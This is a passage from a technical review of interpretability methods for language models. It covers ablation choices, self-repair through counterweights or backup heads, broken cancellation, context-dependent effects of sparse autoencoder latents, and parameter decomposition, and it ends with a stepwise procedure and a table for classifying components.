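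A well-chosen control is often more convincing. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched Gemma 3 at two neighbouring positions, where the activations had the same cosine similarity to the clean ones (0.999). Patching restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one position and none at the other, whereas general disruption would have affected both.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. This is known as self-repair, and it makes the removed component look less important than it is.

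Later components can seem to compensate when an earlier one is removed, and there are two explanations for this. One is that backup components switch on. The other, which Ahmad and colleagues defend, is that the later components were already opposing the removed one, and nothing switches on. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 for every unit the head adds. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −4, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The neuron's contribution has risen from −4 to 0, which looks like help.

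The accounts predict different responses to partial removal. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the loss is large enough, while a standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose:

contribution of a later unit = baseline + slope × dose.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. The researchers varied the dose on those neurons and measured the response of 81 later units (neurons and similar directions in the weights). The slope of response against dose was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, and 52 were counterweights with negative slopes. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance in responses at two other doses, depending on the model.

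This is good evidence for counterweights on that task. But the researchers chose the units because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, they studied only one answer position, and the line holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

Other evidence suggests that counterweights may not explain everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia 410M that fetch information from the context. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as the counterweight account predicts, while backup heads contributed more. The study then kept the fetching heads but cut their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads responded again, but the backup heads did not, so whatever makes the backups respond must reach them indirectly. An indirect route could still be always present, so the result doesn't refute Ahmad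 and colleagues.

Under either account, removing components one at a time will miss the backups, which can look idle in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored the heads of the smallest GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads. Removing each head alone distinguished the backups from other heads barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.60). Removing the three main heads first, then measuring how much more each remaining head mattered, raised the AUC to 0.94.

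### Broken cancellation

Opposing contributions can also make a component or circuit look more important than it is, as with the cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan studied.

The same problem affects tests that keep a small set of components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* found that the original prediction survived in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, but in only 3% when everything else took values from other inputs. Zeroing also removes whatever was opposing the prediction, so the correct token can score higher than in the intact model. In the reverse test, which replaces the chosen components and keeps the rest, the choice of replacement changed the results by at most seven percentage points.

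The choice of ablation also affects which scoring methods look good. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well when the test swapped activations did much worse when it zeroed them. A benchmark result for an importance score therefore applies to the kind of ablation the benchmark used.

### Clear descriptions, unstable effects

A component with a clear description and a proven effect may still have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If the latent worked like a fixed steering direction, these changes would all point the same way.

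The researchers studied two groups of latents from three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One group takes part in recalling which country a city is in. The other is active in tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern. They selected this second group by frequency, including only latents that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples.

Removing nine of these frequent latents in the TopK SAE cut accuracy on a task of matching trigger words to labels from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so high activity alone doesn't explain the drop to 18.4%.

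Yet only three of the 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs had effects in a single consistent direction. Another 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the researchers' categories. The lack of a common direction makes sense for copying, since a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different scores.

The latents for countries had more structure, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a consistent direction. About 19% had effects confined to a few dimensions. The study covers one layer of one model and at most 64 contexts per latent, so the exact shares may not hold for other layers, models or larger samples.

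A steering experiment in one context is therefore weak evidence about others. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 had interpretable latents for the task with Mary and John, but that editing those latents controlled the model less well than editing directions built from labelled examples.

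Scattered effects on the output may also mean that the researcher is measuring in the wrong place. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to predict which latents direct attention in the next layer. They removed each one and compared the effect with that of removing a control latent, which fired on the same token and had an output vector of similar length. For latents predicted to change a token's attention query, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of the control, depending on the layer and model. Such a latent can have a precise function that a list of the words it promotes would not reveal.

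### Learning when a component can be removed

Testing every component on every input by hand is impractical, so parameter decomposition trains a network to predict the results. The method splits each of a model's weight matrices into many simple parts that add up to the original matrix. For each input, the network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each part.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a part as unimportant on an input to the extent that one can remove any amount of it without changing the output. During training, the method multiplies each part by

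mask = importance + (1 − importance) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays whole, while a part with importance 0 can be anywhere between present and absent. The masked model has to reproduce the original output, and a separate penalty keeps importances low, since otherwise the method could set them all to 1.

Because the random masks remove many parts at once, self-repair should distort this method's results less than those of single ablation. If two parts back each other up, some masks would remove both, so they can't both have an importance of 0.

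Averaging a part's causal importance over tokens gives the share of tokens on which the model depends on that part, which is a better measure than the share on which the part is active. An idle head would score low despite running on every token. A part that supplies a constant the model depends on would score high on every token, because the masks shrink parts towards zero rather than towards their average. The method can therefore separate idle parts from needed ones, but separating bookkeeping from content requires another test.

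The importances are also only as accurate as the network that predicts them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that earlier versions gave both occurrences of "bank" in a sentence the same importance, even if only the second affected the output. It adds attention and position information to fix this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to a language model. It treats any weights that the parts don't reproduce as removable on every input, so the parts alone have to account for the model's behaviour.

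### A procedure for classifying a component

The evidence above suggests the following order of tests.

1. Choose the behaviour to measure and the inputs. Include inputs on which the component is strongly active, and report those separately from the overall average.
2. If there are too many candidates, screen them with attribution patching. Check unreliable scores by exact patching, especially for heads with strong sinks.
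3. Apply zero ablation and mean ablation to the same component on the same tokens.
4. Swap in the component's value from an input that differs in one known respect, and then from an input that differs in some other respect.
5. Repeat the tests on other components with a similar activation frequency and size.
6. If the effect is small, remove the component together with possible backups. If it is large, check for a broken cancellation by removing related components as a group.
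7. Find the route. For a head with a sink, change the attention, the sink's value and the whole head separately. For a component that writes large vectors, freeze the normalisation step.
8. Steer last, with doses close to the natural range and in many contexts.

The results describe how a component behaves on the inputs tested, and one component can fit two rows of the table below. The head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes is idle on most tokens but acts as a specialist just after an apostrophe. A broadcast head may supply a constant and also carry some content.

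| Verdict | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Swap with a chosen input | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed constant | Large damage | Little damage | Little effect, whatever the input | A fixed value can replace the output on new kinds of text |
| Idle part | Little damage | Little damage | Little effect | Still little damage after removing possible backups |
| Rare specialist | Small on average, large where it is active | Small on average, large where it is active | Large when only one of the two inputs activates it | Damage exceeds that of controls on the same tokens |
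| Content carrier | Usually large damage | Large damage | The answer changes to match the other input | Little effect when the inputs share the relevant content |
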